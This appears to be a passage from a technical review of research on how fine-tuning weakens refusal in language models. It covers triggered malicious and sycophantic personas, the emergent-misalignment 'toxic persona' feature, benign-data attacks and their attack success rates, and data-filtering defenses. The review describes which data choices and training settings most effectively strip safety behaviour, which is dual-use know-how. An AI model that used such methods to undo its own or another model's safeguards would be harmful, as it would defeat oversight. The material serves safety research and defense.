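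They repeated the experiment with a sycophantic character, which flatters and agrees with the user. Of their characters, this one is the closest to an obedient persona. Without the trigger, both models refused 96% of harmful requests. With the trigger and suitable framing, one model gave harmful help for 58% of requests and the other for 44%.

Su and colleagues also trained models on the malicious character alone, without a trigger. Requests framed to suit that character then succeeded 76% and 81% of the time, while the aligned models answered at most 1% of the same requests. In the Qwen model, activations during successful attacks lay far along a direction for the "evil" trait, while activations during direct requests that the model refused stayed near their usual level. Su and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. It also compares differently worded prompts, so some of the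 difference may come from the framing. Comparing successful and failed requests with the same framing would be more convincing.

A model can therefore have a bad character and still refuse ordinary harmful requests while that character is dormant. Once a prompt brings it out, the character can make the model stop refusing.

### How bad advice activates a toxic persona

Wang and colleagues searched inside GPT-4o for whatever makes narrow training spread so widely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

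$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ measures how active that feature is. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active at each token. They trained it on the middle layer of the base model, using ordinary pretraining text, so it contained only concepts the model had learned before any safety training.

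They ran the 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They named one of the ten the toxic persona. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Most of the other nine relate to sarcasm or fiction.

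The toxic-persona feature's increased activity could be a side effect of misalignment, so Wang and colleagues tested whether changing it altered the models' behavior. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. They limited the steering so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. These results are good evidence that the feature helps cause the behavior, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning works mainly through it, since several other features had similar effects and different datasets activated different combinations.

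Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got much the same result from a similar search in four open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they found that misaligned training amplifies features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

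Vetter and colleagues also found that character training suppresses features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, so it may weaken the old persona as well as strengthen a new one. If the identity-shifting attack does the same, erasing an obedient-persona direction would remove the new persona without restoring the old one.

The proposed explanation for the wide spread is that playing a bad character makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens the character and everything else the model associates with it. Different datasets can evidently produce similar internal changes when they imply a similar character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) extracted harmful-behavior directions from models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports and bad medical advice, and the directions had cosines of 0.65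 to 0.81 with one another.

A post titled *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that fine-tuning only removes the controls that developers placed on top of a text predictor, rather than selecting a new character. The OpenAI comparison is evidence against the simplest version of this view, because GPT-4o without safety training was not broadly misaligned until it was trained on bad advice. But that model still had other assistant training, so the comparison doesn't rule out that fine-tuning removed some control besides refusal.

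*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep different characters distinct and consistent. This damage could accompany a shift toward a darker character, and it would make the effects of fine-tuning harder to undo by steering along one persona direction.

### Using persona directions as a defense

Subtracting a persona feature while the model runs can suppress misaligned answers, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Retraining does, and Wang and colleagues found that only about 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment score of a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some misaligned behaviors had not fully returned to their original levels even after longer retraining. The model retrained on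 health advice had mostly stopped giving malicious answers, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

Persona features can also give early warning. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was malicious, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad data made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code.

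Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach that needs no autoencoder. It compares a model's activations under prompts to show a trait, such as malice or sycophancy, with its activations under prompts to suppress that trait. Developers can use the resulting vectors to predict how narrow fine-tuning will change the model's personality. They can also subtract a vector after training, or add it during training so that training pushes the weights less in that direction, then remove it afterward.

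None of these tests measured whether suppressing a persona restores refusals after an identity-shifting attack. A monitor for malicious traits might miss that attack entirely, because the attack's examples are harmless and the persona it creates is obedient rather than cruel. The toxic persona feature does respond to persona jailbreaks, which gives some reason for optimism about monitoring. However, when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, the model sometimes gave incoherent and mildly misaligned answers with little activity in that feature.

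Ordinary training may not leave a clear trace either. In *Objective Matters* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on math problems only slightly changed how much it agreed with narcissistic, manipulative or callous statements, and most of the changes were indistinguishable from noise unless training ran long. A defender who wants to detect the obedient persona will probably need a direction for obedience itself.

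### Harm recognition under an obedient persona

A persona that adds the same vector to the activations for every request would explain why probes could still detect harm in Llama-2 after the identity-shifting attack, since an equal shift in every score leaves the AUROC unchanged. In the Llama-3.1 experiment, the vector is added at layer 20, well after the depth at which a clean activation is enough for refusal, so everything the model has computed about the request by then is still present.

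The Llama-2 measurements also constrain this account. A compliant persona with a negative cosine to refusal should lower every prompt's score on a probe that follows the refusal direction. If it lowered scores enough, harmful prompts would fall below the probe's old threshold and F1 would drop. F1 didn't drop in the identity-shifted Llama-2, so any decrease must have been small compared with the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, or the persona must have acted mostly through other directions. Probing the steered models could have shown whether Zhong and Li's persona also has such a small effect on the scores, but they ran no probes on them.

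Bosco and Srinivasan's results provide some direct evidence that a probe can still detect harm while a model is in character. They tested two versions of their correction for Falcon-Mamba, one applied to every prompt and one applied only when a probe detected harm. Role-play attacks succeeded 30.0% of the time with either version, so the probe must have caught nearly all the harmful requests where the correction made a difference. However, they had trained the probe on requests inside jailbreak text, so its task was easier than that of a probe taken from an aligned model and applied after an attack.

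## How harmless data weakens refusal

Benign fine-tuning adds a comparison missing from the Llama-2 experiments. Like the identity-shifting attack, it trains only on harmless requests, but it gives the model no persona. Two 2026 studies examined the internals of models trained this way, and both concluded that the models still recognize harmful requests but have become more inclined to answer them. Their conclusion is probably right, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. How much this training damages safety depends heavily on the training method.

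### A hundred ordinary examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Alpaca examples. They also made two variants of each model by first training it on either 256 or about 10,000 extra refusals. The table shows attack success rates, judged by GPT-4o mini, on the 330 harmful instructions from the first comparison of the three attacks. "Full" means training could change every weight.

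| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| with 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| with 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| with 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
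| with 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

Under full fine-tuning, a hundred examples did about as much damage as 5,000. The extra refusals eliminated harmful answers beforehand but gave little protection afterward. Dolly, the other general instruction dataset, had similar effects.

Guo and colleagues argue that safety is much more fragile than a model's other abilities. Their results for Qwen support this better than their results for Llama. After 100 examples, Qwen's attack success rate rose by 56 percentage points, while its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so full fine-tuning had damaged far more than its refusals.

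Llama's 75.4% is also much higher than earlier results for the same amount of random data. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024), fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples with the same learning rate and batch size raised its attack success rate from 0% to only 13.0%. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found no increase in Llama-2's harmfulness score. The 13.0% counts only answers with the maximum harmfulness score, which may account for part of the gap. Llama-2 may also withstand this training better.

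Training settings can matter as much as the data. When Qi and colleagues varied only the learning rate and batch size, the share of Llama-2's answers with the maximum harmfulness score after training on Alpaca ranged from 15.8% to 46.4%. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that conservative learning rates may have led earlier studies to underestimate the risk. The random seed also has an effect. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama on Dolly five times, and at one checkpoint the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A figure such as 75.4% therefore applies only to one model under one training setup.

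### Why LoRA does less damage

Fine-tuning with LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples made the original Llama slightly safer. Guo and colleagues think LoRA protects refusals by restricting how the weights can change. They also tried ASAM, a training method that favors solutions where small weight changes have little effect on the loss. ASAM helped Qwen considerably, but after 100 examples the attack success rate was 32.7% for Qwen and still 63.3% for Llama. Neither method kept Llama safe through 5,000 examples.

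LoRA may have done less damage just because it trained the model less. Guo and colleagues used different learning rates and batch sizes for the two methods, and didn't match them on how well the model had learned the Alpaca answers. LoRA also left Llama's MMLU accuracy at 68.2%, so it preserved general knowledge as well as refusals. Comparing the methods at equal performance on new Alpaca examples would show whether LoRA does anything specific for safety.

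LoRA can do more damage than full fine-tuning. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) trained the same Llama model on preferences between answers, and the attack success rate was 84.6% with LoRA and 63.3% with full fine-tuning.

Harmful examples easily remove a model's refusals even when training uses LoRA. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a three-billion-parameter Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 82% to 95% after LoRA training on benign data. When 5% of the training data was explicitly harmful, the attack success rate was 94% to 96%. Lee and colleagues also used LoRA, and they removed nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals with a hundred harmful examples.

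This difference between harmful and ordinary data is real, but it could lie in how strongly each weakens refusal rather than in the internal route. A harmful example directly trains the model to answer a request it would have refused. An ordinary example can weaken refusal only as a side effect, and a restricted or gentler update may be too small to produce that effect.

### Sharper weights in the last layer

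Guo and colleagues looked for the damage by measuring sharpness, or how strongly a small change to some weights affects the probability of an answer. They paired 100 harmful prompts with fixed refusals. For each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ and each weight matrix $b$, they computed the gradient of the refusal's log-probability and combined the gradients into a Fisher matrix:

$$g_b^{(i)} = \nabla_{\theta_b}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i), \qquad \hat F_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_b^{(i)}g_b^{(i)\top}, \qquad A_b = \lambda_{\max}(\hat F_b)$$

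The sharpness $A_b$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix. Suppose $b$ had only two weights, and two refusals gave the gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. The matrix would then have 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the sharpness would be 9. By this measure, refusals are nine times as sensitive to a small change in the first weight as to the same change in the second.

In Llama, before any extra training, one direction accounted on average for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. Refusal therefore seems to depend on fewer directions. But refusals also resemble one another more than science answers do, and that alone would make their gradients point in similar directions.

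Training on extra refusals lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it near the output. It rose most, 11.2-fold, in the last MLP's output matrix, where the sharpness for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway near the output, through which information that a request is harmful leads to a refusal.

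The increase may result from the lost refusals rather than cause them. Because the refusals are fixed, their gradients tend to grow as the model becomes less likely to produce them. For a one-token answer with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's own logit is $1 - p$. If $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the squared gradient rises 16-fold, from 0.01 to 0.16. Any training that made the refusal less likely would have this effect.

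The earlier hundredfold drop may have the same explanation, since Guo and colleagues took their test prompts from the data used for the extra refusal training. The objection doesn't explain why the middle layers became flatter while the last layers became sharper, so the location of these changes may still be informative. Measuring both sharpness and refusals throughout training would show which changed first.

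Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, also assume that safety depends on a few sensitive directions in the weights, but they treat those directions as sharp from the start. In their theory, harmless training begins almost at right angles to the sensitive directions and then curves toward them. If $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, the weights after a short training time $t$ have moved by approximately

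$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g$$

The first term causes almost no movement along the sensitive directions, but the second can cause movement that grows with $t^2$. The damage grows with the square of that movement, and so with $t^4$. Doubling the training time early on would multiply the damage by 16.

This would explain why refusals can seem stable and then collapse, and why a defense that checks only the first update could fail. But the proof relies on the assumption that the second term points toward the sensitive directions, which Springer and colleagues did not test because it required too much computation. They instead measured how much finished updates overlapped with those directions. The overlap mostly distinguished damaging datasets from safer ones under full fine-tuning, but it had no clear relationship with harmfulness under LoRA.

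### Compliance overtakes refusal

The logit lens shows more directly how benign fine-tuning changes an answer. Guo and colleagues applied it to the Llama variant with 10,000 extra refusals, before and after training on 100 Alpaca examples. At each layer, they compared the highest logit among a set of refusal openers with the highest among a set of compliance openers.

Before the benign training, refusal openers overtake compliance openers in the late layers. Afterward, refusal openers still rise through the middle and late layers, but compliance openers rise earlier and end higher. In the toy margin $G = ah - c$, this looks like an increase in $c$, the general tendency to comply, rather than a fall in $a$, how strongly harm drives refusal. The change is closer to the effect of the identity-shifting attack in Llama-2 than to that of the explicit attack, which suppressed refusal words more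 strongly.

However, Guo and colleagues made this comparison only on harmful prompts. If the refusal openers rise as much on harmless prompts, their rise has little to do with recognizing harm. Testing harmless prompts would also help distinguish the two terms in the toy margin, because an increase in $c$ should lower the margin on those prompts too.

### What patching the last layer shows

Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one layer by layer, at the position that produces the first token of the answer. Copying the final layer's whole state restored 96.9% of the lost refusal margin. Copying in the other direction removed the aligned model's preference for refusing. They conclude that computation in the final layer is the main cause of the change.

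This patch can't establish that, because the final layer's state nearly determines the first token regardless of where the damage began. The missing 3.1% presumably comes from changes that full fine-tuning made to the final normalization and readout.

The restored share grows with depth and is largest at the final layer, so a clean activation in an earlier layer isn't enough to restore the whole margin. The fine-tuned layers above it must contribute to the loss. Some growth is expected under almost any explanation, though, because a later patch leaves fewer altered layers to run. The patch also covers only one position, so attention in the layers above can still bring in altered information from the rest of the prompt.

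The depth curve is thus evidence that the later layers play a role, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the last one. Restoring the original weights of only the last MLP would be a much better test of Guo and colleagues' claim. If the claim is right, most refusals should return even though the rest of the model keeps its fine-tuned weights.

After the explicit harmful attack on Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, a clean activation at layer 15 was enough to restore most refusals. This might mean harmless data does more of its damage in later layers. But Lee and colleagues trained their models with LoRA and replaced activations at every token, while Guo and colleagues used full fine-tuning and patched one position. Either difference could change the layer at which refusal returns.

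### Restoring refusals

Refusal is easy to restore after benign fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0% in a model fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. They see this as evidence that the model still knew what was harmful and had lost only the connection between that knowledge and refusal. They may be right, but the safety examples could also have taught the model to refuse more indiscriminately. They tested the repaired models on MMLU and two other question-answering benchmarks, which don't measure whether a model refuses ordinary requests.

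Starting the answer with a refusal prefix such as "I'm sorry" also reduced the attack success rate, without further training. The rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama variant with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the variant with 10,000. These are about 41% and 4% of the original rates. After the explicit and identity-shifting attacks on Llama-2, about half of the unsafe answers remained even with a much longer prefix.

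These results are weak evidence that benign fine-tuning leaves more of the refusal mechanism intact, because the two Llama variants differ from each other far more than the weaker one differs from the attacked Llama-2 models. A likely reason the variants differ is that one was trained on about 40 times as many extra refusals as the other. The studies also used different prompts and judges.

Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed prefix adds no safety knowledge, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. But that knowledge need not come from safety training, since a prefix also worked on the base Llama-2 model, which had not been safety-trained.

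### Harm recognition and compliance after benign training

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, tried to measure harm recognition and compliance separately in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For harm recognition, they averaged activations at the last prompt token and subtracted the harmful average from the harmless one. A higher score on this direction means that a prompt looks more harmless to the model. For compliance, they used pairs of answers to the same harmful prompts, one complying and one refusing, and subtracted the refusing average from the complying one:

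$$v_l = \bar h_l^{\,\text{comply}} - \bar h_l^{\,\text{refuse}}$$

Each $\bar h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$, averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over all answers of that kind. The two directions were nearly at right angles in the middle layers, so a model could in principle change along one but not the other.

After benign fine-tuning, harmful prompts scored slightly higher on harm recognition, and those scores stayed around zero. Their compliance scores rose much more, starting in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harm but has become more compliant overall.

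The two shifts are hard to compare because each direction has its own scale. A shift of 1 is large if harmful and harmless prompts are 2 apart along a direction, but small if they are 20 apart. Dividing each shift by the original gap between the two groups of prompts would have made them comparable.

The claim about overall compliance also goes beyond what the test can show. Like the logit-lens comparison, the test used only harmful prompts, so it can't separate the two terms of the toy margin. And because the compliance direction contrasts complying answers with refusals, a model about to comply should score higher on it whatever the cause.

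As further evidence that recognition survives, Zhang and colleagues plotted activations along the two directions of greatest variation. Harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups before and after fine-tuning. A two-dimensional plot can rule out a complete loss of the distinction, but it gives no AUROC and could easily hide a partial loss. The separation also doesn't show that safety training survived, since models without safety training separate such prompts well too.

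The two studies agree, and nothing in their measurements suggests that benign fine-tuning makes a model unable to recognize harm. They provide weaker evidence on whether the model becomes more likely to comply with every request or only with harmful ones.

### Examples that pull toward harmful answers

A rival explanation puts the blame on a small part of the data. Some harmless examples may happen to change the weights in much the same way as harmful ones. He and colleagues tested this with gradients. If the model takes one small training step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, its loss on another example $z'$ falls by approximately

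$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle g(z), g(z')\rangle$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss. When $z'$ is a harmful answer, a large inner product means that training on $z$ also makes the harmful answer more likely. He and colleagues scored each benign example by its inner product with the average gradient of ten harmful answers, minus its inner product with the average gradient of safe answers to the same requests.

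Training Llama-2 on the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 66.5%, about the same as training on 100 explicitly harmful ones. Training on 100 random examples gave 13.0%, and training on the 100 lowest-scoring gave 3.8%. The selected examples often contained lists or math. He et al. also found that changing only the format of the answers in a random sample raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that such answers may teach the model to begin with something other than a refusal, which fits the evidence that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens.

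List examples resemble harmful data only faintly, however. The average cosine between their gradients and those of harmful examples was 0.05, compared with about −0.04 for random examples. The difference is still consistent enough to be useful for ranking.

Guan and colleagues selected outliers from harmless datasets by gradient size and answer length, without comparing the examples with harmful data. Fine-tuning on 100 of these outliers raised Llama-2's harmfulness score from 1.2 to 3.5 with Alpaca and to 3.7 with Dolly. Explicitly harmful data raised it to 3.6. An example may therefore be damaging because training on it causes a large change to the model.

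In an experiment that fits this idea, Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in Alpaca and Dolly with answers the model had written itself, then fine-tuned the model on them. Safety fell far less than with the original answers, although the questions and training method were the same. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them should change it little. The result shows that the training procedure alone doesn't remove refusals, but not whether the damage comes from unfamiliar content or simply from the size of the update.

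*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* suggests that examples may also be damaging when they are so similar to one another that the model overfits to them. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on a hundred examples from a group of similar Alpaca questions led to an attack success rate of 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for examples matched to harmful data. But the similar questions were all requests for lists, so the higher rate could be due to the list format rather than the similarity.

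### Is the conflict necessary?

Guo and colleagues tested whether benign data damages safety only when its gradients conflict with safety gradients. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful data, then fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 least similar. The attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. For the two variants with extra refusals, the least similar examples gave rates of about 54% to 55%, compared with 83.0% and 63.4% for random examples. They conclude that conflict makes the damage worse but isn't required for it.

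The test used a weak method to choose the least conflicting examples. As Guo and colleagues describe it, they compared each example only with harmful data. Earlier experiments by He and colleagues had shown that this ranks examples poorly. The 100 examples least similar to harmful data produced an attack success rate of 53.1%, compared with 3.8% when the ranking also used safe answers. Guo and colleagues' 52.7% may therefore come from examples that still conflict with safety but that their ranking did not detect.

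Guo and colleagues ran a second version of the test with Guan and colleagues' method. The lowest-ranked examples gave 66.7% on the original model, again below the random result. On the variant with 10,000 extra refusals, the lowest-ranked examples gave 70.6%, above the 63.4% for random examples. Guo and colleagues describe this version as following the same trend, but the result on that variant doesn't. The second version also tests something different, because Guan and colleagues' score measures how unusual an example is rather than whether it conflicts with safety.

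The conclusion that conflict isn't required is plausible for full fine-tuning of this Llama, where even random data severely reduced both safety and knowledge. A simple check would be to repeat the test with He and colleagues' complete ranking.

### Filtering the data

If some examples do most of the damage, a developer can remove them before training. The filter that Zhang and colleagues built, also called DataShield, scores each example by how far its answer would move the model toward compliance:

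$$\text{CSS}(x) = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big)\cdot \hat v$$

Here $y'$ is the answer in the dataset, $y$ is the answer the model would have given on its own, $h$ is the average activation over an answer's tokens, and $\hat v$ is the compliance direction scaled to length 1. If the dataset's answer lies at 5 along that direction and the model's own answer at 2, the score is 3. To avoid generating an answer for every prompt, the filter uses the activation at the last prompt token in place of $h(y)$. It takes activations from the layer where complying and refusing answers are most distinct, which was layer 14 in both Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen.

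Zhang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% of 10,000 examples and fine-tuned on the rest with LoRA. The table compares attack success rates on one set of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The gradient filter is He and colleagues' ranking with both harmful and safe answers.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No filter | Gradient filter | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
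| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 52.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 17.8% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 60.3% | 26.8% |

The table omits Dolly for the last two models because the published results repeat identical rows for both, probably through a copying error.

DataShield did better than the gradient filter in all four cases, but only Llama-3-8B came close to its original safety. Data outside the worst fifth evidently does damage too. These results confirm that LoRA alone doesn't protect a model once the benign dataset is large enough.

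When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the lowest scores, its attack success rate fell from 11.0% to 0.8%. Using 1,000 random examples instead raised the rate to 26.3%, and using the 1,000 with the highest scores raised it to 47.0%. So, at least with LoRA, whether fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens refusal can depend on which examples are used. This limits Guo and colleagues' claim, based on full fine-tuning, that generic drift is enough to break safety.

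The filter's success is also some evidence for Zhang and colleagues' account of the mechanism, since a direction unrelated to the damage would be unlikely to predict it, but it doesn't show that compliance is the only thing that changes. Gradient methods also predict some of the damage, and they can work at a much larger scale. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public dataset for training assistants, and removed the 20% whose gradients best matched unsafe answers. This cut the success of an automated jailbreak method by up to 22% in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models and largely preserved their abilities.

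The riskiest examples in these datasets may not all be harmless. One of the three high-risk Dolly examples that Zhang and colleagues print asks for help deceiving a parent, and the answer provides it. Training on this example teaches the model to help with something mildly wrong. Part of the damage from benign data could therefore be a weak form of the explicit attack. Removing such examples by hand and repeating the training would show how much of the damage they cause.

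## Evidence that harmful and harmless data teach the same change

Harmful and harmless examples may teach a model the same thing. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for this. An aligned model refuses harmful requests, but it also refuses some harmless ones, for instance because their wording resembles that of a harmful request. Training the model to answer either kind replaces a refusal with compliance. On this view, the two kinds of data differ only in which requests the model learns to stop refusing, and what it learns on harmless requests can carry over to harmful ones.

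Their experiments on behavior support this idea fairly well. The evidence that the models also change in the same way internally is much thinner.

### Two conditions for the change to spread

Wang, Hu and colleagues altered harmless requests so that the aligned model tended to refuse them, then trained models on these requests paired with ordinary helpful answers. They concluded that this training makes a model answer harmful requests only under two conditions. First, the model must initially refuse many of the training requests, since otherwise it has little refusal to unlearn. Second, the requests must lack any surface cue that would let the model learn to answer them without changing how it refuses in general. If all the altered requests shared an obvious mark, for example, the model could learn to disregard the mark and keep refusing other requests as before.

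The clearest evidence comes from two datasets with the same kind of alterations and the same answers, of which only the first had a predictable surface cue. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused 94% of the requests in the first dataset and 91% in the second. Its attack success rate on 520 harmful requests was 5% after training on the first dataset and 69% after training on the second.

Seven more datasets fit the same pattern. In all six datasets with a cue, the model initially refused between 64% and 100% of the requests, but the attack success rate was at most 17%. In the three datasets without a cue, initial refusal rates of 33%, 43% and 91% led to attack success rates of 11%, 32% and 69%, respectively. So neither a high initial refusal rate nor the absence of a cue is enough on its own to produce a high attack success rate.

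Each of these figures comes from a single training run. A gap of 64 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the six datasets with a cue could easily be noise. In the three datasets without a cue, the alterations also became heavier as the initial refusal rate rose, so either could have caused the increase.

A second experiment partly addresses this. The researchers took 100 harmless requests, rewrote each in four ways, and kept the answers the same. The aligned model refused 6% of the requests in the first version, 18% in the second, 49% in the third and 88% in the fourth. After training on each version, the average harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, compared with 1.00 after training on the original requests. This too was one run per dataset, but the steady rise is hard to explain unless how often the model initially refused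 the requests, or something closely tied to it, matters.

The role of the surface cue is less certain. Wang, Hu and colleagues infer that the model relied on the cue from the fact that the change didn't spread, and they can't measure in advance whether a dataset offers such a shortcut. They could test the inference by giving the trained models other harmless requests that aligned models wrongly refuse. A model that had only learned to ignore the cue should still refuse those.

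Two other papers make the account more plausible. *Attack via Overfitting* reports that harmless and harmful examples change the weights in more similar directions when the model already refuses more rigidly before training on them. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that safety training ties refusal partly to harmless wording that happens to occur in harmful requests. If the same wording triggers refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, unlearning one kind of refusal would weaken the other.

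### Data that the model never refused

The main comparison covered three models and several kinds of data. The table gives average harmfulness scores, from 1 to 5, on one set of harmful requests.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly harmful | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |
| Harmless, altered to elicit refusal | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Harmless, chosen for resembling harmful data | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
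| Identity-shifting | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Ordinary harmless | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The altered requests did far more damage than any other harmless data, but much less than harmful data. A moderation model flagged none of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, 94% of answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, but the average harmfulness score was only 2.82, so the model rarely refused but usually didn't give full harmful help.

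Identity-shifting data had almost no effect here, as the account predicts, because the aligned Llama-3.1-8B refused only 8% of the identity-shifting training examples and so had little refusal to unlearn. But the same kind of data broke the safety of Llama-2 in the experiments of Qi and colleagues, and of the same Llama-3.1-8B in *Safety at One Shot*. The attack seems to be sensitive to details of training. *Attack via Overfitting* found that reordering the ten examples could cut the attack's success on Llama-2 from 78% to 8%, which is odd if the attack works by giving the model a new identity.

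It would be useful to measure how often the aligned model refuses the persona examples before fine-tuning, in a setup where the identity-shifting attack succeeds. If the model already answers nearly all of them, the attack must remove refusals in some way other than training the model to stop refusing those examples.

Ordinary benign data raises the same problem. Aligned models refuse very few Alpaca requests, yet Guo and colleagues severely damaged Llama-3.1-8B's safety by fully fine-tuning it on a hundred of them. Wang, Hu and colleagues used LoRA, and ordinary data then had almost no effect on safety, so their experiments barely tested this kind of damage. Their account describes one way harmless data can weaken refusal, but probably not the only one.

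### The same lesson by different internal changes

Even when harmful and harmless data both train a model to stop refusing, they could do so by different internal routes. In the toy margin $G = ah - c$, training a model to answer a request it used to refuse can lower $a$ or raise $c$, as in the two attacks described earlier, or lower $h$ by making that kind of request look less harmful. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect of benign data to rising compliance, but Wang, Hu and colleagues did not examine activations and acknowledge that they haven't established the mechanism.

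One of their checks comes close to addressing the question. After training on the altered requests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.5% of ordinary harmless requests, compared with 3.0% before, so the training didn't disrupt its behavior in general. A rise in $c$ should lower this rate, but at 3.0% it had almost no room to fall.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also tried to show that learning to comply causes the damage, by training models on the same altered requests paired with refusals. If compliance is the cause, these models should stay safe. Their attack success rates fell to zero, but one model also refused every ordinary harmless request and the other refused 66.5% of them. A model that refuses nearly everything will refuse harmful requests too, so the researchers rightly count this control as unresolved.

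### Comparing the weight updates

Without activations, the only internal evidence in *Safety Offset Learning* is a comparison of weight updates. The cosine similarity of two updates measures how far they change the same weights in the same directions and proportions, regardless of the size of the change. Take a model with three weights and three updates, each of length 3:

- Ordinary harmless data: $(2, 2, -1)$
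- Harmless data that the model at first refused: $(2, 2, 1)$
- Harmful data: $(2, -2, 1)$

The first two have a cosine of $(4 + 4 - 1)/9 = 0.78$, so they are quite similar. The last two have a cosine of $(4 - 4 + 1)/9 = 0.11$, so they have little in common.

Wang, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples of each kind and compared the updates to its value matrices early in training. These matrices determine what information attention passes between tokens. The ordinary data had the same requests and answers as the altered data, but with the requests in their original wording. The researchers compared the updates separately over the full matrices and over the 5% of weights in each matrix where the updates from the altered and ordinary requests differed most.

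| Pair of updates | Full matrices | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|
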